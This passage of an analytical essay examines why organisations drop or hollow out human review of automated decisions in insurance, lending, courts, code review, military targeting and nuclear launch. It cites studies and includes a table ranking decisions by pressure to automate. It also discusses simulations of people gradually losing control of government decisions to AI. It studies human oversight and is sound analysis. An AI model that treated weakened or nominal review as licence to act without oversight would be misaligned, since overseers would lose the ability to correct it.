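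A more immediate danger is that automation elsewhere overwhelms reviewers with work. This has already happened to code reviewers at the software company with an output target. Even a court with no rivals and a stable budget could face the same problem if AI made it easy to file three times as many claims. It would have to hire more judges, make people wait longer or spend less time on each case.

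Organisations may then find it hard to reverse the decision, because junior work trains future reviewers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. In Sahoo's simulation, people lose the ability to regain control of government decisions within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These timescales depend on the model's assumptions rather than on data, so they are not useful as forecasts.

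### Why they may last

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They point out that inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt it happen at different speeds. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control, with a growing share of people's work consisting of controlling AI. Breast screening fits this view so far, since certified software has not yet visibly replaced the last radiologist.

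Software development fits less well. A study by He and colleagues found that AI's share of software changes at one company rose from almost nothing to about 90% in roughly a year. At the same company, however, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Old systems may therefore delay automation in hospitals and government offices too, without preventing it permanently.

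Liability could last longer, because an organisation that pays for its errors has a reason to prevent them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the ability to insure AI's results will become scarce and valuable. But an insurance company could cover a machine's mistakes without requiring a human reviewer, and would have no reason to require one if the expected claims cost less than the reviewer's wages. Liability protects review best when errors are expensive and victims can prove them, so it is more likely to preserve review where the error would be a missed cancer than where it would be a refused $350 test.

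Professional licensing is better protection against competition because it applies to rivals too. If only a doctor may refuse a claim, no insurer can undercut the others by leaving out the doctor. Professions have an interest in keeping such laws, and Arizona's medical association proposed the state's law on refusals. But insurers can still compete by having their doctors spend less time on each case, so licensing needs inspections to ensure that doctors actually review the claims.

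Voters can force change where people can't switch to another provider. In Australia, for example, the Labor party promised a royal commission into Robodebt and then won the election. But voters react most strongly to scandals, and they may never notice if reviewers spend a little less time on each case every year.

Some decisions also involve conflicts between values that no outcome measure can settle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes resolving such conflicts among the jobs that people will keep. It also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that tasks without an objective measure of success are hard for AI to learn. He therefore expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years. His argument concerns how well AI can do these tasks, but an organisation may automate them badly anyway if the savings are large enough.

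The need for value choices also protects fewer human deciders than it seems to. If a legislature set the acceptable risk for bail and left the rest to software, legislators would keep their role but judges might lose theirs. Judges' role is safer in sentencing, where a new case can raise a question the law did not anticipate.

Shu and Wei propose a different dividing line, under which AI could make decisions that people can reverse but could not use force or issue binding court judgments. Their proof that this keeps people in control is nearly circular, because it assumes that people keep the final say over the decisions that matter most. But they are right that small risks add up. If each automated decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, a system that makes a million decisions in a year has a 63% chance of causing at least one in that year.

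This is a good reason to want human review, but organisations won't necessarily keep it. An air strike can't be undone the way a false debt can be repaid, yet human review of the strikes that Lavender suggested was reportedly nominal. The stakes for the people affected are therefore a poor guide to how much pressure reviewers face.

### Decisions sorted by pressure

The same insurer can face strong pressure to automate one decision and little to automate another, so the next table sorts decisions rather than whole fields. Pressure is strong if keeping careful review soon causes an organisation a loss it cares about or makes it give up a gain. A law can keep a reviewer in place under strong pressure, but the review is then more likely to become nominal.

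| Decision | Pressure | Main reason | Sign that this placing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending to risky car buyers | Strong | The lender pays for errors, and rivals take its best customers | Lenders that use people keep their profits and market share through several ordinary years |
| Firing at missiles in a heavy attack | Strong | Human approval takes too long | An army approves each shot and loses no more people than one that doesn't |
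| Approving routine insurance claims | Strong | Software is cheap, and the insurer pays for wrongful approvals | Insurers choose to return these approvals to people |
| Refusing small claims or demanding small debts | Strong | The organisation gains from errors that few people contest | Organisations that are free to automate refusals keep careful review for years |
| Merging routine code changes | Strong | Tests are quick, and managers count output | Companies choose to have people comment on a growing share of changes |
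| Lending to unusual businesses, or during a crisis | Moderate | People can learn things that the model doesn't know | Fully automated lenders do as well as others in the next crisis |
| Clearing low-risk mammograms | Moderate | Radiologists are short of time, but patients rarely leave | Most programmes that may drop the last reader do so within a few years |
| Deciding small commercial disputes | Moderate | Organisations compete on cost, but both sides must agree | Companies routinely accept awards that no person has reviewed |
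| Choosing targets for planned strikes | Moderate | Armies want more targets but have time to check them | Armies lose battles because their officers check planned targets carefully |
| Jailing defendants before trial | Weak | The court gains little, and the defendant appears in person | A state lets a score jail people without a judge |
| Choosing public goals | Weak | No outcome measure settles the choice, and voters hold politicians responsible | Voters re-elect a government that lets software choose its goals |
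| Launching nuclear weapons | Weak | A mistake could destroy the country, and submarines can wait | A nuclear state lets a machine launch by itself |

The pressure to replace human underwriters on risky car loans is strong only in ordinary times. In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and colleagues found that the machine had its greatest advantage over humans with risky borrowers. But Khoei compared whole lenders during the pandemic and found that the rise in defaults at fully automated lenders was concentrated among borrowers with lower incomes and credit scores. Human underwriters may therefore be most useful in a crisis with the same borrowers on whom they lose the most money in a normal year.

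The pressure to drop human review may not be strong for routine code changes, because review of AI-written code may have recovered in popular public projects. But those projects rarely have output targets, so the better test is whether companies with such targets also restore review.

It is uncertain how far planned air strikes share finance's pressure to remove human deciders, because armies keep most of the evidence secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace human operators. This is plausible for missile defence, but an army that plans a strike a day in advance gains much less from saving an hour of an officer's time. *Superintelligence Strategy* also considers AI increasingly essential to military command, but it lists meaningful human control among the difficult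 problems still to solve.

### How far to trust the comparison

Twenty-one cases are too few to separate the effects of the features. For example, the organisations that gained from their errors also had customers or claimants who couldn't easily leave. Some of the cases are also closely related, such as the two health insurers.

The cases in the table are also not a random sample. An agency that kept its officers, or replaced them with software that worked well, is much less likely to appear there. This probably makes the link between profitable errors and the loss of human review look stronger than it is.

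Most of the systems were also much weaker than those available in late 2026. A modern AI system could, for example, question a dealer about a borrower's job, which would remove some reasons for keeping people. It could also give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, which would make a reviewer's job harder. We can't tell from these cases which effect would be larger.
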